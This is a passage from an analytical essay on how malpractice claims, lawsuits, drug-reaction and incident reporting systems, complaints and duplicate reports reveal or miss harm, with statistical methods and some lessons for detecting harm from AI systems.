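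Claimants did worse at trial, winning 43 percent of verdicts in cases with an error and 9 percent in cases without, a likelihood ratio of about 4.6. A win at trial was therefore stronger evidence of an error than a settlement was, but claimants lost more than half of the trials involving an error.

The ratio of 2.6 is probably somewhat too high. The researchers could not remove the outcome of the case from the files, so they told reviewers to ignore it. A reviewer who knows that the insurer paid may still be more likely to find an error, which would make payment and error coincide too often. Insurers and reviewers also drew on much of the same evidence, so a misleading expert report could have misled both.

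### Disability and payment in New York

An earlier follow-up of the New York claims largely avoids that problem, because its findings of negligence came from reviews of hospital records. Brennan, Sox and Burstin (1996), in *Relation between negligent adverse events and the outcomes of medical-malpractice litigation*, followed 51 malpractice cases for ten years. Claimants received money in 5 of 9 cases with a negligent injury, 6 of 13 with an injury but no negligence, and 10 of 24 with no injury from medical care. Payment was only about 1.3 times as likely with negligence as without it, so its likelihood ratio as a sign of negligence is about 1.3. The severity of the patient's disability predicted payment, but negligence did not.

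Nine cases of negligence are too few for a firm conclusion. The usual approximation gives a range of about 0.6 to 2.6 for the ratio. That range includes 1, which would mean that payment is no evidence of negligence, and it just reaches the later figure. Random errors by the record reviewers would also have pulled the ratio towards 1.

The 2006 study is about 30 times as large as the New York study and is better evidence that payment depends partly on the quality of care. The New York result about disability can still be right, because an insurer has more to lose at trial against a severely injured claimant, and so has more reason to settle a weak case. A payment is modest evidence of an error. Its size mostly reflects how badly the patient was hurt, although payments in the 2006 sample averaged about $522,000 with an error and $313,000 without one.

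### Delay, cost and claims without an error

On average, claims closed five years after the injury, and a third took six years or more. Most of the delay came after filing, since the median claimant filed about a year after the injury. Researchers who study closed claims are therefore studying care from several years earlier. They could learn of problems sooner by reading new claims, but those files lack the evidence that makes closed ones useful.

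The evidence is also expensive. Administrative expenses, including lawyers and experts, came to about $204 million in the 2006 sample, or roughly $230,000 for every claim that involved an error. Litigation has purposes other than finding errors, but a hospital could review many records for that money.

People who file claims without having suffered an error may be trying to find out what happened. Studdert told the Harvard Risk Management Foundation that filing a claim is an expensive way to get an explanation but sometimes the only one. The data fit this account fairly well. Claims without an error did not involve unusually severe injuries or close calls, as they should have if lawyers were gambling on weak cases. About half of these claims ended with neither a trial verdict nor a payment, which is what we would expect if claimants gave up once they learned more. However, 23 percent went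 to a verdict, compared with 10 percent of claims with an error, which fits the account less well.

### What organisations learn from being sued

Localio and colleagues concluded from the New York records that litigation rarely identifies substandard care. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), the legal scholar Joanna Schwartz studied whether hospitals learn from lawsuits anyway. She interviewed 35 people, nearly all of whom managed risk or patient safety for hospitals, and surveyed a national association of risk managers.

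In the survey, 58 percent said that more than a tenth of claims and lawsuits alleged negligence they had not known about. A respondent could give that answer even if almost 90 percent of them revealed nothing new, and the other 42 percent reported a smaller share. Only 413 members, about 8 percent, replied, and those who found lawsuits useful may have been more willing to answer.

A few of the people Schwartz interviewed thought the unfamiliar allegations were false. Schwartz replies that about two-thirds of the claims in the 2006 study had merit. But the claims that surprise a hospital may be less likely than average to have merit, and nobody seems to have reviewed them separately.

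Direct comparisons of reporting channels are more persuasive. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston sorted the contents of five channels, and Schwartz reports how often each contained allegations of errors in diagnosis and treatment:

| Channel | Share alleging errors in diagnosis and treatment |
|---|---|
| Malpractice claims | almost 25% |
| Patients' complaints | 12% |
| Reports to risk managers | 7% |
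| Staff incident reports | 1.1% |
| Executives' visits to wards | none |

These are shares of each channel's contents, so they don't show which channel caught the most errors, but they do show that claims contain a kind of error that staff almost never report. Hospitals design incident reporting for events that someone notices at the time, such as a fall or the wrong drug. If a radiologist misses a tumour on an X-ray, nobody has anything to report until the cancer appears years later, perhaps at another hospital. The slowness of lawsuits helps catch such errors, because patients can still sue long after staff have stopped looking.

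Staff also fail to report errors they know about. Lori Andrews studied a hospital where senior doctors told new residents not to fill in incident reports. Over two years, only about 13 percent of the patients who made claims had an incident report on file. Administrators may have heard about some of the other cases from the risk managers, who kept their own files on likely claims.

Claims from many hospitals can reveal dangers too rare for any one hospital to notice. The American Society of Anesthesiologists began collecting closed claims in 1983 and found 14 sudden cardiac arrests among the first 900 claims, a pattern that practitioners had not recognised. About ten years after the project began, the rate of anaesthesia errors had fallen to 1 in 200,000, from between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000. Commentators give the project most of the credit, but without a comparison group they cannot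 rule out that other improvements in the same years explain the fall.

Malpractice claims can improve safety only if someone reads them. More than 95 percent of the hospitals in Schwartz's survey used information from lawsuits to improve safety, but most police departments do not. While working as a civil rights lawyer in New York, Schwartz interviewed corrections officers who did not know how many times they had been sued, according to Michigan Public (2023). Schwartz's *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* found that officials rarely have much useful information about suits against their officers.

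Schwartz also studied five law enforcement agencies that do pay attention to lawsuits: the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department and the police in Seattle, Portland, Denver and Chicago. Such departments learned from lawsuits about illegal searches, warrantless entries into homes and improper car chases, which officers did not have to report. One department noticed a cluster of suits over head injuries involving the night shift at a single station. After it retrained the officers and supervised them more closely, blows to the head and lawsuits declined.

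### What discovery adds

A complaint on its own contains one person's account of what happened, which a lawsuit can test against the organisation's own records. In discovery, lawyers can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can order a party to comply and can punish it for destroying evidence. Internal investigators often have weaker powers. Schwartz points out, for example, that the Chicago police gave officers a week or more to answer investigators' questions in writing. The injured person's lawyers also have a financial reason to keep looking and no colleagues in the organisation to protect.

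Prisoners in New York City sued the Department of Correction over excessive force, and the department had to hand over thousands of reports its officers had written. Two experts hired by the prisoners found that officers often used force in isolated parts of the jails and against mentally ill prisoners, and that they justified it with stock phrases. The department already had these reports, but had tracked only the number and severity of incidents and injuries.

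A lawsuit can also pay for an investigation that nobody else has done. General Motors engineers knew that some Chevrolet Cobalts stalled on the road, but could not explain why later cars did not. One of the company's engineers had approved a new ignition switch in 2006, reportedly without telling anyone else there. The parents of Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt, sued in 2011 and hired an engineer named Mark Hood. He took her switch apart and compared it with a new one from a dealer. The two had the same identification number but different designs. His comparison, which neither the company nor the federal safety regulator had made, led to a recall of 2.6 million cars.

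The lawsuit gave Hood a reason to look and someone to pay for his time, but finding the defect did not depend on any legal power to demand documents. A company that investigated complaints as thoroughly as he did could have found it without being sued.

These lawsuits produced useful information, but nobody knows how many others did not. In the hospital survey, 72 percent of respondents said that discovery "often" or "sometimes" produced new and useful information about safety. Schwartz acknowledges that the contribution of lawsuits is difficult to isolate, because organisations combine information from lawsuits with other sources.

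Many cases also end before discovery, or never begin. Lawyers turn down clients whose likely award would not cover the cost of the case. A federal judge can dismiss a suit at the outset if the filing lacks enough facts to make the claim plausible. Those facts may be in the defendant's files, which is a problem for patients who suspect a concealed error and for people who sue AI companies.

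## Voluntary reports about drugs and hospital errors

A doctor who suspects that a drug has injured a patient can tell a regulator without hiring a lawyer or proving that anyone was at fault. A nurse who sees a patient fall can file an incident report with the hospital. These voluntary channels remove most of the obstacles that keep patients from suing, but they still miss most of the harm. Drug regulators have long known this, so they use the reports to find dangers that nobody suspected and use other sources to estimate how many people a drug has injured.

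### Drug reactions

Researchers can estimate what share of drug reactions reaches a regulator by monitoring patients in a hospital or general practice and then checking which reactions anyone reported. Hazell and Shakir collected 37 such studies from 12 countries, which gave 43 estimates. The median estimate was that 94 percent of reactions went unreported, according to the summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. The typical reporting rate was therefore about 6 percent, somewhat higher than the rate at which victims of negligence make malpractice claims.

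The middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 percent unreported, so between 2 and 18 percent of reactions were reported. At those rates, 100 true reports of a reaction might represent about 560 cases or 5,000.

Staff do not reliably report even the worst reactions. In studies of particular drugs and particular serious reactions, a median of 85 percent still went unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin dies and peels away, is hard to overlook. Yet Canada's reporting programme received reports of only 4 percent of 674 episodes over six years, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. At one Australian centre, staff filed reports for 71.6 percent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, but that centre may be unusually diligent, so its rate is probably not typical of severe reactions in general.

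Surveys of staff can make reporting look more complete than it is, because a doctor who reports one reaction and ignores twenty still counts as someone who reports. Hailu and Mohammed (2020), in *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia*, reviewed 13 studies of health workers and found that about 42 percent had reported a reaction in the previous 12 months. A third of the workers did not know how to file a report, which explains some of the underreporting.

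### Hospital incident reports

The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits federal health programmes, made a similar comparison for hospitals in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). It took a random sample of 780 Medicare patients discharged from hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened their records, and physicians then read the 420 cases that looked suspicious. The physicians found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, not always through an error. HHS OIG described each event to the hospital and asked whether any incident reporting system had recorded it.

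Hospitals gave answers about 293 of the events and had recorded 40 of them, or 14 percent. They had recorded only 2 of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. The true share recorded may be somewhat higher, because some hospitals may have lost reports in the roughly two years that had passed, or withheld them for fear of liability.

HHS OIG also asked why nobody had reported the other events. The answers came from hospital administrators, who were partly guessing at what their staff had thought.

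| What happened to the event | Share of all events |
|---|---|
| Staff reported it | 14% |
| Staff usually report such events but did not report this one | 25% |
| Staff did not see it as something to report | 62% |
| – no error was apparent | 12% |
| – it was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| – it did little harm, or staff remedied the harm | 11% |
| – it was not on the hospital's list of events to report | 9% |
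| – such events happen often | 8% |
| – symptoms appeared after the patient went home | 5% |
| – the patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| – no reason given | 2% |

(Rounding prevents the shares from adding up exactly.)

If the administrators were right, many of these injuries went unreported because staff reported mistakes and the injuries did not look like mistakes. Fear and laziness did not explain most of the missing reports. For the 25 percent of events that staff would normally have reported, administrators suspected that staff lacked time or assumed a colleague would file the report. Reporting all of those events would have raised the capture rate to only about 38 percent.

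Staff were also more likely to report familiar kinds of harm. They reported every fall in the sample, as hospitals train them to do, but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. A manager who ranked dangers by the number of incident reports would have spent money on preventing falls and overlooked harm from catheters.

HHS OIG repeated the study with patients who left hospital in October 2018. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) found that hospitals had missed 49 percent of the events, compared with 86 percent in the earlier study, but the two figures are not comparable. Of the 266 events for which hospitals answered, they had definitely captured 94, or 35 percent. HHS OIG could not tell whether they had captured another 16 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.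 The capture rate therefore rose from 14 percent to somewhere between 35 and 51 percent.

The later study also counted events that hospitals found through other surveillance systems. Reviews of medical records flagged 54 percent of the captured events and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40 percent. Hospitals seem to have become better at finding harm without waiting for a report, but these figures are little evidence that staff now report more of what they see. Hospitals again most often explained missed events by saying that staff had not considered the event to be harm (46 percent). In another 18 percent of cases, capturing such events was not standard practice. Severe events were no more likely to be captured than temporary ones.

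Reports also help only if hospitals act on them. In the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed a policy after 5. In the later study, hospitals had investigated only 17 of the 48 captured events for which HHS OIG had enough information to see what followed.

A legal duty to report also didn't ensure that hospitals passed on what they knew. In *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), HHS OIG found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body. Hospitals reported 5 of those 15 and voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79. The rules may have helped, but hospitals still didn't report most of the events the rules covered, even though they had found them. Legislators who want AI companies to report incidents may likewise find that a legal duty is not enough.

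### Comparing reports with one another

A regulator with incomplete reports cannot calculate how often a drug injures the people who take it, but it can check whether a particular injury makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug. Statisticians call this disproportionality analysis, and its simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio.

Suppose that a database contains 100,400 reports, each about one drug and one suspected reaction. An analyst wants to know whether a new drug damages the liver and sorts the reports into four groups:

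| | Liver injury | Any other reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | *a* = 20 | *b* = 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 1,000 | *d* = 99,000 | 100,000 |

The analyst first calculates the share of the new drug's reports that concern liver injury, which is 20 out of 400, or 5 percent. For all other drugs, the share is 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1 percent. The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second:

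PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 5% / 1% = 5

Liver injury makes up five times as large a share of reports about the new drug as of reports about other drugs. Analysts then check whether chance is likely to explain the difference. Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio of at least 2 counts as a signal if it is based on at least three reports and passes a statistical test.

Underreporting does not distort the method's result if doctors report every problem with a drug at the same rate, however low. If they became twice as likely to report each problem with the new drug, the database would contain 40 liver injuries among 800 reports instead of 20 among 400, and the share would still be 5 percent.

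But a ratio of 5 does not mean that the drug makes liver injury five times as likely. The ratio's denominators are reports, not patients, so the 20 liver injuries could come from a thousand people who took the drug or from a million. The ratio also depends on the drug's other effects. If the drug also caused a harmless rash that led to another 1,600 reports, liver injury would make up 20 of 2,000 reports, and the ratio would fall to 1 although the drug was just as dangerous to the liver. A safer drug with few other side effects could therefore have a higher ratio than a more dangerous one.

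The drug may not have caused the reported injuries. Doctors might prescribe it mainly to patients whose livers were already failing. A high ratio gives investigators a hypothesis, which they have to test by reading the cases and comparing patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not.

### Publicity and lawsuits

Disproportionality analysis fails when people become more willing to report a particular reaction to one drug, as happens after publicity. Suppose a harmless drug has 400 reports, of which 4 concern liver injury, and its ratio is 1. A law firm then advertises for clients with liver damage, and 12 of the people who respond file reports. Liver injury now accounts for 16 of 412 reports, and the ratio is about 3.9, which passes the rule of thumb for a signal.

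*Vaccine adverse event reporting system reporting source* (Goodman and Nordin, 2006) found this effect in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the American database to which anyone can report a suspected reaction to a vaccine. At the time, many families were filing lawsuits claiming that vaccines had caused autism. The researchers downloaded the public files in July 2004 and searched the reports for words suggesting litigation. They then reviewed every report of the symptoms most common in the litigation-related reports, including autism, neuropathy and speech disorders.

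In the most recent years of the data, most reports about overdoses, neuropathy and thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury, were connected to litigation, as were many reports about autism. Anyone who plotted autism reports by year would have mistaken part of the growth in lawsuits for a rise in illness. A lawyer could then have cited the rising count to support the lawsuits that had helped produce it.

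Reports connected to litigation can still be true, but they arrived when they did because someone was preparing a case, and families with the same symptoms but no lawyer were less likely to appear in the data. An analyst can search for reports that mention a lawsuit and remove them, though the search may miss litigation-related reports that don't mention a lawyer. Removing them also doesn't correct for the effect of news coverage on people who never contacted a lawyer.

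Open databases can also contain nonsense. VAERS once accepted a report that a flu vaccine had turned a man into a huge green monster, according to the medical blog Respectful Insolence (2008). The report was removed only because Laidler, who was behind it, agreed. A single absurd report does little damage to a database of this size, but hundreds of plausible reports from people who have all heard the same rumour do far more.

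Reports can also increase without an obvious campaign. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, reports of serious drug reactions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times as fast as the number of outpatient prescriptions. Greater drug use therefore explains only part of the growth, and a greater willingness to report reactions may explain some of the rest.

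### Doctors who attract many complaints

If the reporting rate is low but similar for everyone, complaints can still show where problems are concentrated. Marie Bismark, who also led the New Zealand study of injury claims, tested this idea in Australia with Spittal and other colleagues (2013). They assembled 18,907 formal complaints that patients had made about doctors to the country's health ombudsmen. The complaints covered a decade and named about 11,000 doctors, according to Medical Xpress' *Complaint-prone doctors can be identified before complaints occur* (2013). Three percent of Australia's doctors accounted for 49 percent of the complaints, and 1 percent accounted for a quarter. On average, doctors in the top 3 percent drew about 31 times as many complaints as other doctors.

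The concentration of complaints is weaker evidence than it seems, because chance alone can make rare complaints look concentrated. If 100 complaints fell at random on 1,000 equally good doctors, all the complaints would land on about 95 doctors, fewer than 10 percent of the total.

Luck would not make complaints persist, however, and the more complaints a doctor had already drawn, the more likely another became. The researchers also took account of traits such as specialty and sex, and estimated that a doctor's risk of a further complaint within two years ranged from under 10 percent to over 80 percent. A regulator that wanted to prevent complaints could therefore concentrate on a small group of doctors.

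Hickson and colleagues reported in 2002 that doctors in one large American medical group who drew more complaints from patients also faced more lawsuits, even after allowing for how much clinical work each doctor did.

Neither result shows that these doctors injure more patients. Some may work in specialties where treatment often goes badly, like the neurosurgeons in New York who faced many lawsuits without being more careless. Others may be rude, which makes patients more willing both to complain and to sue. Still, someone with limited time to investigate would do better to start with a doctor who has received ten complaints than with one picked at random.

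### Comparing complainants with users

The proportional reporting ratio compares reports with other reports, while Dai and colleagues compare reports with the people who were exposed. If people over 65 make up 10 percent of a system's users but 30 percent of those who complain, they are over-represented by a factor of 3. Either the system harms them more often than other users, or they complain more readily.

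To separate these explanations, the analyst has to assume a limit on how differently the groups report. Dai and colleagues divide the number of reports from a group, true or false, by the number of its members who suffered harm. If this ratio for older users is at most *b* times the average for all users, then

relative risk ≥ over-representation / *b*

where the relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If *b* is 1.5, an over-representation of 3 means that older users suffer harm at least twice as often as the average user. If *b* could be as high as 3, the complaints show nothing about their relative risk. The analyst never needs to know the reporting rate itself, only how much it can vary between groups.

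Reports arrive one at a time, and an analyst who checks the figures after each one has many chances to mistake a coincidence for a pattern. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, one of which works like a series of bets. These tests remain valid however often the analyst checks.

Suppose the analyst wants to know whether older users, with their 10 percent share, file more than 20 percent of the reports. They start with one imaginary dollar and bet that the next report will come from an older user. At the highest stake, each report from an older user multiplies the money by 1.8, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If older users file exactly 20 percent of the reports, the money does not grow on average. If they file 40 percent, it grows by an average of 20 percent per report. In practice, the test adjusts the stake as reports come in.

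A player in a fair game has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever turning one dollar into 290. An analyst who bets one dollar on each of 29 groups, and raises an alarm only when one of those bets reaches 290 dollars, therefore has at most a 10 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm. If older users filed 40 percent of the reports, an analyst using the highest stake would typically raise the alarm after about 56 reports.

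Dai and colleagues replayed the VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and looked for any group whose share of the reports was more than twice its share of the vaccinations. The betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk. The researchers already knew which reaction to examine, though published cases might have led an analyst to it at the time. They had to estimate how many people in each group had been vaccinated, because the government published vaccination data by age and by sex separately.

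A second experiment shows what happens when the assumption about reporting fails. Dai and colleagues took data on mortgage applications to three large American lenders in 2019 and counted a refusal as harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. They had no real complaints about these refusals, so they simulated some. In one simulation, the applicants with the weakest finances were the most likely to complain, even though their refusals did not count as harm. One of the simpler tests, set to detect an over-representation of 1.6, then flagged groups whose true risk averaged only 1.05 times normal. At the same setting, the betting test did better, flagging groups whose risk averaged 1.71 times normal.

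In that simulation, one group's ratio of reports to harm was 2.7 times the average. An over-representation of 1.6 therefore guaranteed only that the relative risk was at least about 0.6, which is no evidence of extra harm. The betting test found groups that were at greater risk, but the analyst could not have used the formula to be sure of that in advance.

Lawyers who recruit clients from one group for a lawsuit, or a warning that circulates within that group, could break the assumption in the same way. The analyst must also know what share of all users belongs to each group, and companies rarely publish such figures for AI systems. Because the method compares groups, it would miss a system that harmed all of them equally. The groups can also be defined by product rather than demographics. Dai and colleagues suggest comparing reports across batches of a medicine, and an AI company could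 likewise test whether one version of a model draws more than its share of complaints.

### Learning from duplicate reports

The number of reported incidents cannot show how many went unreported, but repeated reports of the same incident can help. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* uses repeated reports to estimate how quickly city residents report problems such as fallen trees. Once the first report establishes that a tree has fallen, later reports show how often people report a tree that is known to be down.

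The researchers start counting just after the first report and stop when the city inspects the tree or when a fixed period ends. They leave out the first report because every incident in the data has one, so including it would make residents look more diligent than they are. If reports of an incident arrive independently and at a constant average rate, the estimate of that rate is simple:

reporting rate = later reports / total time observed

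Suppose the city observes three fallen trees for 10, 20 and 30 days after their first reports and receives 2, 1 and 3 more reports. That is 6 reports in 60 days, or 0.1 per day, so the first report of a fallen tree comes after 10 days on average. Under the same model, if trees lie in the street for 10 days before a neighbour clears them away, nobody reports a share of *e*⁻¹, or about 37 percent. If they lie there for 30 days, the share is about 5 percent.

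The researchers applied the method to more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and more than 900,000 reports to two city departments in Chicago. Some neighbourhoods reported the same type of incident three times as quickly as others. In New York, reports came faster in areas with higher incomes and more college graduates. The researchers also checked their estimates against storms, since they knew roughly when those trees had fallen. If a city sent crews wherever the most reports came from, it would neglect neighbourhoods that report more slowly, even if just as many trees fell there.

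The method depends on people reporting independently. The estimated rate will be too low if residents don't report a tree because they see that somebody already has, and too high if a photograph of the tree spreads online and draws dozens of reports. Each caller must count only once, so the researchers used anonymised caller details from New York to remove repeat reports. Trees that few people pass will seldom enter the data, so the estimate will describe the more visible ones.

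The greatest obstacle to using the method for medicine or AI is that it requires incidents that several people can see. Hundreds of people may walk past a fallen tree, but often only one patient knows about a drug reaction, and only one user sees a harmful conversation with a chatbot. If that person says nothing, nobody else can file a first report or a duplicate. The method could still suit a fault that many users encounter, such as an outage or a wrong answer on a public page, if the company recorded which reports concerned the same fault. Even then, it would measure how often people report the fault, which depends on both how many people see it and how willing each of them is to report it.

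## Why injured people stay silent, and when a few reports are enough

Most victims never speak up, and the best way to encourage them depends on why they stay silent. A simpler complaint form may help people who are put off by the paperwork, but it won't help those who don't know that anything went wrong.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path from an injury to a dispute into three steps. People name an injury when they recognise that an experience has hurt them. They blame when they hold somebody else responsible and believe that something could be done about it. They claim when they take the grievance to whoever they blame and ask for a remedy, which need not be compensation.

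Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years in the trade. They began to seek compensation for asbestosis only after they recognized this as an illness and held an employer or manufacturer responsible for it.

If 30 percent of the victims who reach each of the three steps get past it, only 2.7 percent get past all three, which is close to the share of negligently injured patients who made malpractice claims. Doubling the share who take the last step, perhaps with a better complaint form, would raise the total only to 5.4 percent. Felstiner and colleagues similarly argue that legal aid and small claims courts mainly help people who have already named an injury and blamed someone for it.

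People who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury or to complain about it. Publicity can change that. After a woman described on Chicago television winning damages from the police for a strip search during a routine traffic stop, hundreds of women called the station with similar stories. The broadcast prompted their calls, much as lawsuits prompted reports about vaccines.

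The theory is hard to test. A researcher who asks workers about their symptoms may cause them to notice an illness they had ignored. Reviews of hospital records avoid this problem because they don't require questioning the victims. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* objects that the three stages are indistinct and that many unperceived injuries cannot realistically be recorded. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review of 572 articles that use the theory, finds that people do not move through the stages in a straight line. For example, a patient may complain to get an explanation and learn only from the answer that they were injured. The multiplication of percentages above is therefore a simplification.

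Injured people may stay silent even when they notice the harm. *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* (Weil, Costa and Schneider, 2026) surveyed American shop and restaurant workers to measure labour law violations directly, and found that 38 percent had experienced one. Of those, 26.5 percent complained, mostly to management, and 1.4 percent reported it to a state or federal agency. The researchers attribute the gap to fear of retaliation, though some of the workers who stayed silent may not have known that the law was on their side. Union membership was associated with an eightfold increase in complaints to the government, which suggests that protecting people who complain can matter as much as informing them.

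### Which cases lawyers accept

An American patient who decides to sue usually needs a lawyer, and most lawyers will decline the case. *Uncovering the Silent Victims of the American Medical Liability System* (Shepherd, 2014) surveyed 259 lawyers who represent malpractice plaintiffs. More than three-quarters said they reject over 90 percent of the cases they screen, mainly because the damages are too small or the expenses too high. More than half would not accept a case worth less than $250,000, even if they were almost certain to win. When they were less certain, most wanted at least $500,000.

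These lawyers are paid only if they win, typically about a third of the award. Many assume a case will cost about $100,000 to litigate. If the award is $300,000, the lawyer earns $100,000, the same amount they risked. A lawyer who won only half of such cases would at best break even, before counting the hours spent on them.

Damages depend partly on lost earnings, so a lawyer stands to earn less from the same injury if the victim is retired, a child or a parent without a paid job. Some states also cap payments for pain and suffering, which make up most of what these victims could recover. This may help explain why the patients in Colorado who did not file claims were so much older than those who did.

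Shepherd argues that many victims do not claim because they can't find a lawyer. The survey of lawyers is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. It went to 23,026 email addresses, many of them out of date or belonging to people who did other work, so nobody can calculate a response rate. Lawyers who were worried about their business may also have been more likely to answer. Lawyers can only turn away people who ask for help, and in the Florida survey only about a tenth of the families with a bad birth outcome had asked. Patients in New Zealand claimed about as rarely as Americans, although they did not need a lawyer. Lawyers therefore probably affect which victims sue more than how many come forward.

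### Which disputes reach trial

Most claims end without a verdict, and those that reach trial are not representative of the rest. The best-known explanation is in Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1982). Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* explains how it works.

Imagine every dispute on a line, according to how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the legal standard. Neither side knows exactly where its own case lies, so each makes an estimate and works out the plaintiff's chance of winning. They go to trial if

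*P*ₚ − *P*_d > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

where *P*ₚ is the plaintiff's estimate of that chance, *P*_d is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, *C* is what a trial would cost the two sides together, *S* is what settling would cost them, and *J* is the amount at stake. If a trial costs $60,000 more than a settlement and the stake is $300,000, the estimates have to differ by more than 20 percentage points.

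When a case is close to the legal standard, a modest disagreement about the facts can send it to trial. The plaintiff might estimate a 50 percent chance of winning while the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 16 percent. In a weak case, the same disagreement might produce estimates of 2.2 and 0.1 percent, a difference too small to justify a trial. Trials therefore consist largely of close cases. If both sides predict accurately and have the same amount at stake, plaintiffs should win about half of them, however careful or careless defendants are in general.

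Klerman and Lee report that nearly all studies find a rate of victory different from that last prediction. Priest and Klein assumed that about 99 percent of American cases settle, but later research puts the figure at around two-thirds, so the parties must be worse at predicting verdicts than the theory requires. In other models, one side knows more than the other. Doctors who know their care was poor settle, while those who know it was good go to trial, so plaintiffs lose most trials.

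The broader claim, that trials are unrepresentative, has much better support. Klerman and Lee think the best test may be the review of closed malpractice files, in which claims with an error went to a verdict less than half as often as claims without one. They also describe a natural experiment in thirteenth-century England, where judges began to demand jury verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had settled. The rates of guilty verdicts in settled and unsettled cases differed by more than a factor of two. However, Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, found that settlements and court awards in New York were very similar in size, as they would be if chance decided which cases settled. They also show that models with selection can produce the same pattern.

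If an AI company settles the strongest claims against it and fights the weakest, it will win most of its trials, so those wins would be poor evidence that its product is safe.

### The same injury from a doctor and from a chatbot

Suppose a doctor prescribes ibuprofen to a retired woman who already takes a blood thinner, a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding. A week later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach. A retired man on the same blood thinner asks a chatbot what to take for back pain. It recommends ibuprofen, and he is hospitalized with the same injury.

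Both of them know that they bled, but they don't know at first that anybody made a mistake, because blood thinners can cause bleeding on their own. The woman's doctor can see the prescription in her records and may tell her what went wrong. The man's doctor learns that he took ibuprofen but probably never asks who suggested it.

If the woman does find out, the obvious person to blame is her doctor, whose job included checking for such combinations. The man is likely to blame himself, because he bought the tablets on his own after reading an answer that probably appeared above a warning that the chatbot can make mistakes.

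If they both decide to claim anyway, the woman can get a copy of her records, and another doctor can testify about what a competent doctor would have done. A lawyer may still turn her down because she recovered fully and had no earnings to lose. The man faces the same problem, and he also has to show that he would not have taken ibuprofen without the chatbot's advice. Experts can say what a doctor should have told him, but there is no settled standard for what a chatbot should have said. The company's terms may also require him to use private arbitration, so even a successful claim might leave no public record.

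| | Patient injured in hospital | Person harmed by an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing who was involved | Usually knows who provided the care | A chatbot user knows; a rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved |
| Proving the cause | Has to separate the treatment from the illness | Often also has to show what they, or someone else, would have done without the AI |
| Records | The hospital holds them, and the patient can usually get a copy | A user may have the conversation, but the company holds the technical records and everyone else's conversations |
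| Standard of care | What a competent practitioner would have done | No agreed standard for most uses |
| Where the dispute goes | Usually settlement or court | Often arbitration, if the user accepted terms that require it |
| Victims who never dealt with the defendant | Uncommon | Common, for example the target of a fake image or the reader of a false report |

Arbitration clauses generally do not bind people who never accepted the terms, such as the target of a fake image. But those people have no chat with the AI to show a lawyer, and they may not know which company's system to blame.

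Proving what caused a harm is difficult even for experts with good records. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide in which investigators attributed five deaths to the treatment, without knowing which patients had received it. Three of the five had been given a placebo. A complaints desk has less evidence to work with, often just a single message from a stranger.

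Even if neither person files a claim, a reviewer like those in the New York study could find the woman, because her hospital record contains both the prescription and the bleed. The man's hospital record contains the bleed, but the chatbot's advice is in his conversation, which a different organisation holds. Someone would have to link the two records to count him as a victim of the chatbot.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

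*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) contrasts two ways the US Congress can supervise government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, legislators look for problems themselves. They read documents, commission studies, observe agencies in the field and hold hearings, according to a lecture summary from MIT OpenCourseWare. In fire-alarm oversight, legislators set up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies, then wait for someone to complain.

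McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, explains why politicians prefer to rely on complaints, or "fire alarms". They spend less time searching for trouble, they know that any trouble they hear about matters to some of their constituents, and they can take credit for fixing it. He adds that it doesn't hurt them politically if scattered groups fail to take part, because such groups seldom become an electoral force. That may be a good reason for a legislator to rely on complaints, but it is a poor one for a safety regulator, because victims who don't know they are victims are among the most scattered groups.

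Complaints may also come from people with something to gain. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that people who raise an alarm are by definition affected by the decision, so their reports are not necessarily credible. In the model she discusses, a source can be credible because it takes costly action, faces a penalty for lying, or wants the same outcome as the listener. Filing a lawsuit is more expensive than clicking a complaint button, which is one reason to expect lawsuits to miss more harm but provide stronger evidence of the harm they report.

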